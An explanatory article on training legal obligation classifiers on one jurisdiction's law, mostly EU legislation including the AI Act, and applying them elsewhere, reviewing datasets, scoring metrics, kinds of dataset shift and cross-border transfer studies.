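# Using Obligation Classifiers Trained on One Jurisdiction's Law to Track AI Duties in Another

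## What an obligation classifier does and what transfer means

An obligation classifier is a language model that labels passages of legal text by whether they impose a duty and, in many versions, what kind. The user splits a statute into provisions, which may be sentences, paragraphs or whole sections, and the classifier labels each one. Classifiers are useful mainly because there is too much law for people to read. The European Union alone published about 180,000 legal acts between 1952 and 2023 (Brandsma, Blom-Hansen and colleagues, *Computational identification of regulatory statements in EU legislation*, 2025).

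Legislatures and ministries on several continents have written new duties for the people who build and use AI systems. The texts differ in language and drafting style, and a company that operates in several jurisdictions has to know what each one requires. Labelled examples are much scarcer than laws because trained readers take a long time to label them. This has led to interest in transfer, which means training a classifier on the rules of one legal system, the source jurisdiction, and applying it to those of another, the target jurisdiction.

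### The parts of a duty

Article 52(1) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, concerns general-purpose AI models, which can perform many distinct tasks, and in particular those powerful enough to count as presenting "systemic risk". In the consolidated wording of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, one sentence contains six separate pieces of information.

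| Part of the duty | In Article 52(1) |
|---|---|
| Deontic type | Obligation ("shall") |
| Addressee | The provider of the model |
| Action | Notify |
| Condition | The model meets the criterion in Article 51(1)(a) |
| Recipient | The European Commission |
| Deadline | Without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the criterion or the provider learns that it will |

The deontic type of a provision is its normative kind: obligation, prohibition, permission, right or power. The addressee is whoever must carry out the duty. Many classifiers recover only the first row of the table, which limits what a compliance officer can do with the output. The condition in Article 52 also only refers to a criterion set out in a different article, so a model given only Article 52 cannot identify what triggers the duty.

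Unlike the duty in Article 52(1), the duty to report serious incidents is spread across several paragraphs. On the European Commission's *Article 73* page, paragraph 1 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report such incidents to the market surveillance authorities. Paragraph 2 sets an outer limit of 15 days. Paragraph 3 shortens this to two days for widespread infringements and for one listed category of incident, paragraph 4 makes it ten days where someone has died, and paragraph 5 allows the provider to send an incomplete report first. A classifier that works sentence by sentence could label paragraph 1 perfectly without showing the company when the report is due.

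### Why "shall" is a poor guide

Searching for the word "shall" is an unreliable shortcut for finding obligations, because the word also appears in sentences that don't require anyone to do anything. Brandsma and colleagues give the standard counterexample, which closes many EU decisions: "This Decision shall enter into force on the date of its adoption." The sentence has the same modal verb as the notification duty in Article 52(1) but no addressee.

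Article 52(3) uses "shall" in both ways. If a provider's arguments against the systemic-risk label fail, the Commission "shall reject" them, which is a duty on the Commission, and the model "shall be considered" a model with systemic risk, which changes its legal status without requiring anyone to act. "May" also has two uses. In paragraph 2 the provider may present arguments, which is a permission. In paragraph 4 the Commission may designate a model as presenting systemic risk, which is a power because using it changes the provider's legal position.

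The cue is also unreliable in the other direction, because many duties are written without it. *Towards Regulatory Compliance* (Breaux, Vail and Antón, 2006) lists every phrase that signalled a right or a duty in four sections of the HIPAA Privacy Rule, the American regulation on health records. "Must" dominates the list, and "shall" does not appear. Italian drafters often use the plain present tense instead of a modal verb. For example, "gli utenti presentano la domanda" ("users present the request") is a recognised way of ordering users to present it.

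### Three families of method

The oldest approach is to write the cues down by hand. Requirements engineers, who turn outside demands into software specifications, adopted it early because hospital systems had to comply with HIPAA. Breaux and colleagues manually extracted 46 rights and 79 obligations from 5,978 words of regulation, spending 42 person-hours analysing the text and developing a method, and another nine applying it. Kiyavitskaya, Zeni and colleagues, in *Automating the Extraction of Rights and Obligations for Regulatory Compliance*, then put the phrase list into a tool called Gaius T., which processed the whole HIPAA Privacy Rule, nearly 34,000 words, in under three seconds. On one section it marked 15 obligations where a human analyst had found 17. It did far worse on the conditions attached to them, finding 5 where the analyst had found 54, partly because it counted only those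 that came from internal cross-references.

The same team then tried an Italian law on website accessibility, in one of the first cross-border attempts. They warned that keyword and syntax rules "cannot be naively adapted to other languages and jurisdictions". Their own adaptation supports this, since they translated the English phrases and then added a rule treating present-tense, passive and impersonal verbs as signs of obligation. With this rule, the tool marked 26 obligations and the human annotator marked 24, but these are only counts, so some of the 26 may be wrong. A second difficulty was that Italian sentences often omit the person who bears the duty, while the official English translation usually includes it. A classifier that reads translations may therefore be working with easier text than the original law.

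Later rule systems work on grammar instead of word lists. The rule that Brandsma and colleagues wrote looks for a verb governed by "shall" or "must" and follows the grammatical links from it to a noun for someone capable of acting, which is roughly their definition of a regulatory statement. Sleimi, Sannier and colleagues (2020), in *An Automated Framework for the Extraction of Semantic Legal Metadata*, derived their rules from 200 statements in Luxembourg's traffic laws and added a machine-learning step to tell apart the roles people play in a sentence. The share of assigned labels that were correct fell from 97.2% on traffic law to 82.4% on five other fields of Luxembourg law, including labour, health and the penal code, a drop of almost 15 points within one country's law. The share of true cases the system found fell only slightly, from 94.9% to 92.4%. Rules take expert time to write but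 very little computing to run, and at least part of the writing has to be repeated for each new kind of text.

An encoder such as BERT turns a sentence into numbers that represent each word in its context. LEGAL-BERT has the same design but learned general language patterns from legal documents. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights on labelled examples of one task, from which the model learns its cues. In *EURO-5K*, Koniaris, Kotronis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned both models to find reporting obligations, meaning duties to submit information to an authority, using 5,253 labelled sentences from 136 EU acts. Improvement slowed markedly after about 3,000 examples. LEGAL-BERT scored less than two points higher than ordinary BERT, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

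Labelling the training data is the expensive part of building an obligation classifier. Koniaris and colleagues started with annotations by legal experts, found many unusable, and put the rest through rule-based filters, review by a language model, blind checks by two people and three rounds of searching for missed cases. Electricity adds very little to the cost, since five training runs of a BERT model used about 0.07 kilowatt-hours, less than it takes to boil a litre of water.

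Prompted large models need no training set. The user describes the task in words, perhaps with a few examples, and the model's weights don't change. In *From Regulation to Requirements*, Nair and Anish (2026) gave GPT-5 an instruction with no examples and ran it on all 972 clauses of the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The model labelled whether each clause implies something that a software system must do, which is a little unusual as a label. They had refined the prompt on 30 clauses of a third EU law, the Data Act. The work required one model call per clause, plus six engineers to label the two laws so that the model's answers could be checked. Prompting does not remove the need for that labelling. A prompt also still has a source jurisdiction, because whatever its author learned about tricky cases from those 30 European clauses went into the instructions.

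### Scoring a classifier

Precision is the share of flagged provisions that really belong to the class, and recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags. Write TP for true positives, FP for false alarms and FN for misses:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)  and  recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Two common scores fold these into one number. F1 weighs precision (P) and recall (R) equally, and F2 gives more weight to recall:

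F1 = 2PR / (P + R)  and  F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

Koniaris and colleagues ran three untrained methods on the same 788 test sentences, of which 263 contained a reporting obligation. The prompted model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, with five examples and a single untuned prompt. The values in the F2 column are calculated from their counts.

| Method | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
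|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 60 | 6 | 203 | 0.909 | 0.228 | 0.365 | 0.268 |
| Grammar rule | 196 | 80 | 67 | 0.710 | 0.745 | 0.727 | 0.738 |
| Prompted model | 246 | 137 | 17 | 0.642 | 0.935 | 0.762 | 0.857 |

The keyword rule is right ten times out of eleven when it flags a sentence, but it misses more than three quarters of the duties. The prompted model misses only 17 duties but raises 137 false alarms. It barely beats the grammar rule on F1 but is well ahead on F2. F2 is probably the better guide for tracking legal duties, since a lawyer can strike out a false alarm in seconds but has no way to notice a duty the classifier missed. Fine-tuning improved on all three methods, with an F1 of 0.883 for LEGAL-BERT and 0.891 for a fine-tuned version of the same Llama model, a gap too small to mean much.

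Precision in any such table depends on prevalence, the share of provisions that actually belong to the class. Here that share was one in three because the researchers built the set that way. F1 can also be calculated in different ways. Nair and Anish report F1 scores of 0.82 on the GDPR and 0.78 on the AI Act, but these are macro-averages, the mean of the F1 for clauses in the class and the F1 for clauses outside it, so they do not belong in the table's F1 column.

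All these scores treat the human labels as the truth, and humans disagree. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two annotators, corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two annotators in *EURO-5K* reached a kappa of 0.613. If each marked a third of the sentences as positive, they would agree by chance on five ninths of them, and that kappa would mean they actually agreed on about 83%. On that assumption, they disagreed on roughly one sentence in six despite using the same written criteria. A classifier's F1 of 0.89 is measured against the final labels, after those disagreements were settled.

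### One sentence, two parties

A label such as "obligation" is incomplete unless it specifies whose obligation it is. *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language* (Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) introduces LEXDEMOD, a dataset of 7,092 sentences from 23 American lease contracts, labelled from the standpoint of a named party. In "Tenant shall pay the rent to the Landlord", the same "shall" expresses an obligation for the tenant and an entitlement for the landlord. Sleimi and colleagues take this idea from Wesley Hohfeld's 1917 scheme, in which one party's right entails another party's duty.

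"Shall" made up 44.6% of the words and phrases that annotators marked as carrying normative force in LEXDEMOD, and it appeared under all four of obligation, entitlement, no-obligation and no-entitlement. About a fifth of the marked passages contained no modal verb, only wordings such as "agrees to". Sancheti and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a larger relative of BERT, on sentences that each began with the name of the party to consider. It reached an F1 of about 78 out of 100, compared with about 58 for a version trained without the party's name.

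The researchers also tested transfer from leases to other contracts. The lease-trained model scored 69 on rental agreements and 48 on employment contracts, while hand-written rules scored 33 and 37. The model's score dropped steeply on employment contracts because it had been trained on text about tenants and landlords, not employees and employers. When the researchers retrained it with party names swapped for random placeholders, the employment score rose to 65 and the rental score fell slightly to 66.

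These results are outdated as evidence about today's models because the encoder dates from 2019. The new test sets were also tiny (470 sentences from three employment contracts and 154 from four rental templates), and every contract was in English, so no legal border was involved. The mechanism is still relevant to AI laws, which have their own names for the parties they regulate, such as "provider" and "deployer" in the EU Act. A classifier that has tied obligation to those words could misclassify duties in a statute that regulates the same companies under other names. Masking the names is easy to try, though it will probably reduce performance on texts where the old names still fit.

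### Three kinds of shift

"Transfer" covers several different changes at once, and probability notation helps to separate them. Let x be the text of a provision and y its label. A body of labelled law is then a joint distribution p(x, y), which factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(x) describes how often each wording occurs, p(y) describes how common each label is, and p(y | x) describes which label is correct for a given wording. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts the standard kinds of shift by which of these factors changes between training and use.

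Input shift, which the machine-learning literature calls covariate shift, occurs when p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same. Moving from EU law to the HIPAA rule, which uses "must" in place of "shall", is an example, but the shift can also occur within a single subject. Before studying the HIPAA regulation, Breaux and colleagues compiled 14 signal phrases from a fact sheet summarising it, and only three appeared in the sections they later studied. Trained models are affected too. When Koniaris and colleagues checked which words weighed most in their BERT models' correct answers, "Commission" came top, ranking among the leading words in 36 to 40% of them. That cue is useful in EU law but disappears where reports go to an attorney general or a ministry. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classification* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) surveys many such cases, in which a model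 relies on a feature that merely happened to accompany the right answer in its training data.

In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x | y) stays the same, so duties look the same as before but are rarer or more common. One in three EURO-5K sentences contains a reporting obligation, whereas the raw collection behind them had 30,432 annotations across 187,829 sentences, about one for every six, and many of those annotations later proved wrong. Even running the classifier on a complete statute from the same legal system would therefore be a case of label shift.

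Definition shift, which the literature calls concept shift, changes p(y | x), so the same wording has a different correct label. For example, Breaux and colleagues label "may not" an obligation (a duty to refrain), while Sancheti and colleagues label it a prohibition. A model trained on the first scheme and scored on the second would mislabel the phrase every time, even though its meaning is the same in both. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), this kind of shift can occur where classes are "defined relative to some frame of reference", and a legal system is clearly such a frame. If a statute and a voluntary code both contain the sentence "developers shall publish a safety report", only the statute creates an enforceable duty, but the sentence itself doesn't show whether it is binding.

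The three kinds of shift also differ in how early they can be detected. Input shift is visible in the target statute before anyone labels it. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) likewise assumes that the new distribution of texts is known under input shift, but that the new distribution of labels is unknown under label shift. Detecting label shift, a change in how common duties are, requires labelling at least a sample of the target law. Definition shift may not be visible in the text at all. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks it as the hardest kind for any learning system, because the change occurs outside the data the system learned from, and concludes that the model needs further training, possibly on newly labelled examples. A move between jurisdictions will usually involve all three at once, so a drop in F1 alone does not show which of them caused it.

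### Detection, typing and mapping

Tracking AI duties across borders involves three tasks. Detection is finding that a provision imposes a duty. Typing is identifying what kind of norm the provision contains. Mapping is matching the duty to one in another legal system. A tool can do well at one task and badly at another.

LEXDEMOD measures the gap between the first two. Sancheti and colleagues' best model reached an F1 of 73 when it only had to locate the words carrying normative force, and 60 when it also had to give the right deontic type for the party in question. Locating the words is a little narrower than detecting a duty, since permissions have such words as well, but it is clear enough that the model often found normative language and got its type wrong.

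Mapping needs information that neither of the other labels contains. A good classifier would label Articles 52(1) and 73(1) of the AI Act as obligations, and a finer one would label both as reporting obligations. They are not counterparts, however, because a model's capabilities trigger the first, a serious incident triggers the second, and the reports go to different authorities. To match either with a foreign rule, someone has to compare the condition, addressee, recipient and deadline, which the labels omit.

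*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of whether AI agents stay within the permissions their users gave them, contains a small example of mapping. A language model extracted 150 provisions from eleven legal instruments in four jurisdictions, and the study then grouped them by function. Its "data minimisation" group holds an article of the GDPR, an article of China's network data rules and a principle from Hong Kong's privacy ordinance. Grouping by function is a sensible way to map, and it can succeed even where detection has failed. One of the 150 provisions was assigned the right topic but imposed no binding duty, so the study left it out of its main analysis.

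Two provisions can also correctly map to each other when their deontic types differ. Article 17(1) of the GDPR gives a person the right to obtain the erasure of personal data from the controller, the organisation in charge of that data. Another legislature could reach the same result by ordering companies to delete data on request. A typing model would be correct to label the first a right and the second an obligation, but a mapping tool that compared only obligations would never match them.

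## Three European datasets that define an obligation differently

A classifier can fail even within one jurisdiction if the people who test it define "obligation" differently from those who trained it. Three teams have labelled English-language EU legislation for duties, each for its own reason. Brandsma and colleagues wanted to count rules so that political scientists could compare how densely the EU regulates different fields. Minkova, Chakravarthy and van Dijck (2023) sorted norms into the five deontic types in *Low-Resource Deontic Modality Classification in EU Legislation*. Koniaris and colleagues looked only for duties to report to an authority, partly because the European Commission wants to cut the reporting burden by a quarter.

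The table applies the three schemes to sentences from the studies. An asterisk marks a label the researchers assigned, and the other labels follow from their definitions.

| Sentence, shortened | Counting rules | Five deontic types | Reporting duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member States "shall ensure" that the water supply follows a risk-based approach | Rule | Obligation | No* |
| "They shall immediately inform the Commission thereof" | Unclear, as "they" is not a named actor | Obligation | Yes |
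| Notifications "shall be made within three working days" to the competent authority | Not a rule, as nobody has to act by name | Obligation | Yes* |
| "Only activities linked to the closure of the programme may be carried out" in certain months | Removed before labelling | Obligation* | No |
| An electronic complaint form "shall be accessible" | Not a rule | Right* | No |

Every row contains at least two different answers. The law and the language are the same throughout, so these differences reflect only definition shift. A foreign statute would also introduce new wording.

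### An actor in every rule

Brandsma's team took its definition from the institutional grammar tool, a political science framework that splits a rule into the party it binds, the modal verb, the action, the condition and the sanction. A sentence counts as regulatory if it contains the party, the modal verb and the action, and names the party with a noun for someone who can act. "Citizens must separate their recyclables" counts, but a second sentence that begins "This must be done by them under the following conditions" does not, because including it would count one rule twice.

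This definition is sensible for measuring density but awkward for tracking AI duties. Article 14 of the AI Act provides that high-risk AI systems "shall be designed and developed" so that people can oversee them. The grammatical subject is a system, and the duty applies to the company only through Article 16, which requires providers to make their systems comply. A classifier that followed the definition would therefore keep Article 16 but discard the oversight requirement in Article 14.

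Two members of the team, both specialists in EU policy, labelled about 7,200 sentences, seven from nearly every combination of 52 years and 20 policy areas. Each labelled half, and they conferred only in exceptional cases, so there is no measure of how often they would have disagreed. The team then trained a small classifier on LEGAL-BERT's output for each sentence. Its accuracy was 0.84, with precision of 0.80 and recall of 0.79 on regulatory sentences. The grammar rule had an accuracy of 0.80, with higher precision (0.86) and lower recall (0.70). Using a version of LEGAL-BERT that had also been trained on 5.4 million Indian legal documents gave an accuracy of 0.83, so the added training on another country's law made no visible difference.

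Krippendorff's alpha between LEGAL-BERT and the grammar rule was 0.58. Alpha corrects for chance much as kappa does, and its inventor set 0.667 as the minimum even for tentative conclusions. Because the two classes were roughly equal in size, this means the methods gave different answers on about one sentence in five. One method was wrong on 16% of sentences and the other on 20%, so both were wrong on only 7 or 8%. Choosing the correct answer every time they differed would therefore give about 92% accuracy. Brandsma and colleagues suggest using the grammar rule whenever it finds an actor and LEGAL-BERT otherwise, but they leave the combination to future work.

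Their errors explain the disagreement. The grammar rule looks actors up in a dictionary, so it missed sentences whose actor was "It", "They" or an unfamiliar acronym such as "ISSB". "Deployer", the AI Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system, could easily cause the same problem. LEGAL-BERT handled pronouns and acronyms but accepted as obligations sentences that name no one, such as "The data exchange shall comply with [a technical document]". Such mistakes made up around 1% of the test set.

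The annotators had marked "It shall inform the Council of any difficulties" as regulatory, although the written definition requires an actor noun. LEGAL-BERT learned from their labels, so it picked up a looser definition than the one in the paper. Anyone reusing a dataset would benefit from reading a few hundred labels as well as the guidelines.

### What the filter on "shall" and "must" removes

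Before labelling, the team discarded recitals and annexes and kept only sentences containing "shall" or "must", which left about 600,000 candidates from roughly 120,000 documents. The filter drops duties phrased as "is required to", bans phrased as "may not", and every power that begins "the Commission may". Discarding the annexes also matters because the AI Act lists most of its high-risk uses in Annex III, and without that list a company can't tell whether the high-risk duties apply to it.

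The filter also inflates the scores. The recall of 0.79 was measured only on regulatory sentences that passed the filter, so a duty containing neither word could not count as a miss. Recall over a complete statute would be lower, but the data cannot show by how much.

Large prompted models don't need such a filter, but they may apply a similar one without being told to. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) reports how often several models judged moral sentences to express an obligation, with and without modal words. In one set, GPT-4o judged that 6% of the original sentences expressed an obligation, compared with 99% after the researchers added expressions of obligation. When those expressions were negated, the figure was still 89%. The numbers do not carry over to current models reading statutes, because the test used moral sentences and a model from 2024, but they are a good reason to include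 duties without "shall" or "must" in any test.

### Ninety per cent accuracy and no bans

Minkova and colleagues drew 200 provisions at random from EU regulations in force. Three law students labelled them after more than three months of practice, and an arbiter corrected departures from the guidelines. The team split the provisions into sentences and clauses and fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT separately on each student's labels, reasoning that lawyers can honestly disagree. The best model, trained on the first student's labels, had an accuracy of 0.90, but its scores by class look quite different.

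| Label | Test sentences | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 141 | 0.95 |
| Permission | 20 | 0.80 |
| None | 20 | 0.92 |
| Prohibition | 6 | 0 |
| Right | 4 | 0 |
| Power | 2 | 0 |

The model misclassified every prohibition, right and power in the test set. Those three classes make up only 12 of the 193 test sentences, so these errors lower accuracy by only about six points. Labelling every sentence an obligation would have given 73% accuracy. The failures are visible in the macro-averaged F1, which is 0.45.

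The model labelled five of the six bans as obligations and one as containing no norm. It also labelled all four rights as obligations and both powers as permissions. It therefore detected most of the norms but failed to identify their type. That is tolerable for someone who only wants a list of passages to read, but a compliance system that relied on these labels would list a forbidden practice as something the company has to do.

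AI bans are vulnerable to this failure because there are so few of them. The AI Act lists its prohibited practices in just one of its more than one hundred articles, which opens with "The following AI practices shall be prohibited". A classifier could mislabel that entire article with almost no loss of overall accuracy, even though breaches of it carry the Act's highest fines. The opening sentence would also be hard to classify under Brandsma's definition, because it contains "shall" but doesn't name who must refrain.

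Minkova and colleagues tried cutting the number of obligations from 444 to 88, which lowered LEGAL-BERT's accuracy to 0.78 and its precision on obligations from 0.91 to 0.61. They also tried focal loss, a training method that gives more weight to examples the model finds hard. The three rare classes stayed at zero both times. The first student had marked only 17 prohibitions in total, so at most 11 remained for training, too few for reweighting to help. A much smaller network with no pretraining did better, with an F1 of 0.67 on prohibitions and 0.33 on rights, though still zero on powers.

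These counts are very small. The small network found four of seven prohibitions. LEGAL-BERT found none of six, but its true recall on prohibitions could still be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. On the other two students' data, LEGAL-BERT scored higher on the test set than on its own training set, which is usually a sign of a lucky split, so the team based its detailed analysis on one student's labels. The students diverged most on powers, marking 9, 16 and 20 of them in the same text, while their counts of obligations were within ten of each other.

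The study is out of date as a measure of what language models can do. Its small network classified "only activities linked to the closure of the programme may be carried out" as a permission, apparently because it did not account for "only", and a current large model would probably get that right. But with any model, a classifier can miss bans and still have high accuracy if bans are rare in the data, so a vendor who quotes only accuracy has not shown that its legal classifier can find them.

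### A classifier for reports and nothing else

Koniaris and colleagues use a much narrower label in EURO-5K, where a sentence counts only if it passes five tests. It must contain a reporting action such as "notify", use mandatory language, have a regulatory or oversight authority as the recipient, concern information instead of conduct, and mainly impose the duty instead of describing what the report should contain. The AI Act's incident-reporting requirement passes these tests. Its human-oversight requirement fails because it concerns conduct, and the duty on providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content fails because the public is not an authority.

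The raw annotations behind the dataset show how much labels can change even when the documents stay the same. They come from the *Annotation of Reporting obligations in EU legislation dataset* (2024) by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. One legal expert read each document once, and according to the dataset's record, the annotations may be inconsistent and may include definitions, recitals and exceptions. The five tests and the rest of the clean-up reduced more than 30,000 annotations to 1,751 sentences.

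The team ran all seven of its models, the best of which score about 0.89 on the team's own data, on two outside collections. It describes the first as Brandsma's held-out test set. The sizes confirm this, since the collection has 1,451 sentences, as does the test file listed in the data record, *Reproducibility data for a study of regulatory statements in EU legislation*. The second collection contains 257 reporting duties. In the table, "adapter" means the team trained a small add-on and left the model's original weights unchanged.

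| Model | F1 at home | Recall on 1,451 sentences | Recall on 257 duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fully fine-tuned | 0.865 | 0.145 | 0.840 |
| BERT, adapter | 0.773 | 0.171 | 0.887 |
| LEGAL-BERT, fully fine-tuned | 0.883 | 0.158 | 0.864 |
| LEGAL-BERT, adapter | 0.791 | 0.169 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, adapter | 0.891 | 0.119 | 0.677 |
| Mistral 7B, adapter | 0.866 | 0.150 | 0.879 |
| Saul 7B (legal pretraining), adapter | 0.869 | 0.165 | 0.903 |

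### Does low recall show specialisation?

Koniaris and colleagues interpret the low recall of 12 to 17% as a success, because Brandsma's labels cover rules of every kind and a model meant to detect reporting duties should flag few of them. To check, they read 25 flagged sentences from each model, 175 in all, and judged that 145 (82.9%) were reporting duties. Most of the other 30 were closely related, such as duties of conduct or duties to publish.

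This is good evidence that most of the flagged sentences were genuine reporting duties. It doesn't show how many the models missed, because the team did not count the reporting duties in the 1,451 sentences. Fully fine-tuned BERT flagged 116 sentences, and about 107 of them were genuine if the sample of 25 is typical. That would be about 89% of the reporting duties if the collection holds 120, but only about 45% if it holds 240. BERT's recall against Brandsma's labels would be 0.145 either way. Relabelling the roughly 700 regulatory sentences for reporting duties would show how many it missed, and would take little work compared with building the original dataset.

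Someone who wants a list of all duties would get much worse results. The published figures imply that about 709 of the 1,451 sentences are regulatory by Brandsma's definition. The model with the highest recall found about 121 of them, so the list would omit nearly 590 duties, and nothing in the output would indicate the gap. Calling such a tool an "obligation extractor" would mislead a company preparing for the AI Act, even though its makers would consider the label accurate.

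The two teams also seem to disagree about the sentences that the models did flag. Between 3 and 13% of them are not regulatory at all by Brandsma's labels, but Koniaris's team read its 175 and found some regulatory content in every one. Passive sentences that name no actor, such as the one about notifications within three working days, are a likely cause of the disagreement.

### The 257 duties

Recall on the second collection was 68 to 90%, which looks far more like successful transfer. The sentences come from Chuor's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Transforming Unstructured Text into Structured Representations*. Chuor started from 558 EU documents and kept sentences whose main verb was on a list of reporting verbs. Llama 3 then marked the parts of 257 duties, such as who reports and by when, and people checked the results.

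All 257 are positive examples, so a program that flagged every sentence would score 100%. Selecting sentences by verb also removed duties with unusual wording, which are the ones a model is most likely to miss. The examples that Chuor prints include reports on medicines and animal welfare, and the five EURO-5K training sentences that Koniaris and colleagues print include rules on the supervision of financial groups and on failing institutions. These details don't quite fit Koniaris and colleagues' description of the test as a new domain, finance, to which their models had no exposure. The result is best understood as recall on clearly worded reporting duties from other EU acts, which is useful but doesn't show how the models would perform on a foreign legal system.

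The true figure is probably a little higher than the raw one. BERT with an adapter missed 29 of the 257, but the team found that its definition deliberately excludes most of these, such as sentences about the Commission informing Member States of measures taken. The team classed a few as genuine misses, including "the marketing authorisation holder may notify the Agency". But under the second of the five tests, a sentence with "may" is not a reporting duty, so the team did not apply its own definition consistently to another group's data.

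Llama had the highest F1 in the jurisdiction it was trained on but the lowest recall on both outside collections, where it missed 83 of the 257 duties and Saul missed 25. Anyone who chose a model for use abroad by its home score would have chosen the one that missed the most duties. Llama had only one training run, so chance may have contributed to its results.

The adapter versions of BERT show the reverse pattern, with lower scores on EURO-5K and higher recall on outside data. Koniaris and colleagues suggest that adapters preserve more of the base model's general competence and pick up less of EURO-5K's style. Another possibility is that the adapter version flags sentences slightly more readily, which a collection without negatives cannot penalise. The F1 on EURO-5K requires the model to mark the exact boundaries of the duty. Judged only by which sentences it flagged, BERT with an adapter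 did about as well as the fully fine-tuned version, with 248 true cases against 244 and 34 false alarms against 24.

### Institution names as cues

The BERT models rely on other institutional names as well as "Commission". The team measured this with LIME, a method that deletes words from a sentence at random and records how the prediction changes. "Authority" was among the leading words in about one in six of the correctly identified duties, and "Member", from "Member State", in about one in seven. For the three larger models, the team looked at attention weights, which measure something different, and found that "Member" and "shall" ranked higher than "Commission". These results come from 50 sentences, half of them negatives, so the kinds of words that rank highly are more informative than their exact order.

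Brandsma and colleagues ran LIME on 300 of their own sentences and found a different kind of word to be influential. Of the 25 most influential words for the regulatory class, 15 were verbs. "Following" was among the strongest signs of a non-regulatory sentence, because amendments often state that an article "is replaced by the following", a phrase that occurs in 275 of the 7,200 labelled sentences.

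The difference probably comes from the labels. Every sentence in Brandsma's data contains "shall" or "must", so a model can't separate the classes by the presence of a modal verb and has to rely on the action instead. In EURO-5K the recipient helps to decide the label, so learning the names of recipients helps a model. Both sets of cues are reasonable for their tasks, and both come from the same body of law.

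Recall would probably fall but not collapse on a statute that requires reports to bodies with other names, because the models also use the verb. In one sentence that contains both a duty to notify the Commission and a duty to make something public, LIME showed "notify" pushing BERT towards a positive answer and "public" pushing it away. The size of the drop is unknown because the team did not remove the names and measure recall again. The closest evidence is the lease experiment by Sancheti and colleagues, in which replacing party names with placeholders helped on employment contracts. Replacing the names of authorities might also help, but a program would first have to recognise which foreign bodies are authorities.

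Some of the dependence on EU institutions comes from the labels themselves. The guidelines accept "Member States shall report" without a named recipient because a reader of EU law can assume the report goes to the Commission. Other legal systems have their own unstated recipients, which an annotator has to know.

The dependence is clearest in the software that Koniaris and colleagues built around their models. After a model finds a duty, a converter records who reports to whom by matching the text against a list of common EU bodies, including the European Central Bank and the financial regulators. On typical EU text, this produces a valid record for 60 to 80% of the duties found. The list would match very little in a foreign statute until someone rewrote it. A smaller problem is that the converter uses "addressee" for the body that receives the report, while elsewhere the word means the party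 that must act.

A team can rewrite a list in an afternoon, but a new definition requires newly labelled sentences, and the learning curves for EURO-5K give a rough idea of how many. Fully fine-tuned BERT models began to find duties with about 100 training sentences, while Llama needed more than 1,000. Saul, which had been pretrained on a large amount of legal text, reached almost half of its final performance with ten. Beyond 2,000 sentences, the models performed much alike. Gains slowed at about 3,000, but the last 700 or so sentences added three to five points, which a team with money left might well want. These curves describe training from scratch on EU law. A team that began with an EU-trained model might need fewer foreign examples, but Koniaris and colleagues left legislation from outside the EU to future work.

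## Food-safety and medical-device rules across borders

Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot (2025) ran the kind of test that Koniaris and colleagues left to future work. In *An Empirical Study on LLM-based Classification of Requirements-related Provisions...*, they trained models only on Canadian food-safety provisions, and the models scored about as well on US provisions as on Canadian ones. For medical devices, by contrast, Han and Ceross (2026) found in *Measuring Cross-Jurisdictional Transfer of Medical Device Risk Concepts with Explainable AI* that risk concepts taken from EU law barely helped to predict how US and Chinese regulators classify them.

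The two results are compatible because most of the US food sentences that mattered were about weight, which means the same thing in both countries, while a device's risk class is a legal status that each regulator defines for itself. But neither result is as strong as its headline figures.

### Labels for a temperature sensor

The food study began with Stratosfy, a company that monitors fridge temperatures in restaurants and supermarkets. Its customers wanted features to help them demonstrate compliance, so the company needed to know which provisions affected its software. Hassani and colleagues decided that deontic types were not enough, because food regulations rarely mention software. An engineer who knows that a sentence is an obligation still doesn't know whether the system needs a thermometer, a scale or a place to store certificates.

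They built their labels through grounded theory, a method in which researchers derive categories from the material as they read it. They started with 12,240 sentences from the Safe Food for Canadians Regulations and the more detailed federal requirements for meat and eggs. After setting aside unrelated and repetitive passages, they labelled 688. Their 18 provisional categories shrank as they merged or dropped overlapping ones, which left three main labels:

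| Main label | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Mass, size, temperature, colour, firmness, water content, pathogens |
| Data | Information printed on a food label, and other information that a business must collect or keep |
| Time constraint | Intervals, deadlines and frequencies |

Another label, "overall", marks any sentence that has at least one of the other labels. None of the labels depends on whether the sentence orders, forbids or allows something. A rule letting a shop keep fish for two days would get the same time label as a rule ordering the shop to throw it away after two days. The labels therefore correspond to details of a duty, such as the two-week deadline in Article 52(1) of the AI Act, and the experiment did not test whether a model can detect duties in another jurisdiction's law.

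### The Canadian and US scores

The test set had 400 sentences. 350 came from Canadian requirements for products absent from the training data, such as dairy, fish, honey and maple syrup, and 50 came from material published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Two graduate students in computer science labelled the sentences after a two-hour training session. Both students read 20 of the sentences, and they disagreed once. They could add categories but added none, which is some evidence that a scheme built on Canadian law also fits US texts.

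On all 400 sentences, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had 89% precision and 87% recall for the overall label. The same model without fine-tuning, prompted with definitions and five examples, had 65% precision and 97% recall. These figures imply that the prompted model flagged about 334 sentences when only 224 were relevant, so a user would still have to read five out of six. The examples were unusually good because the researchers chose them after studying hundreds of provisions, and they call the result a "best case".

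Precision would be lower on a complete regulation. Hassani and colleagues estimate that only about a quarter of the paragraphs in the Canadian regulations are relevant. If that proportion also holds for sentences and the error rates stay the same, precision would fall to about 68% for the fine-tuned model and 33% for the prompted one.

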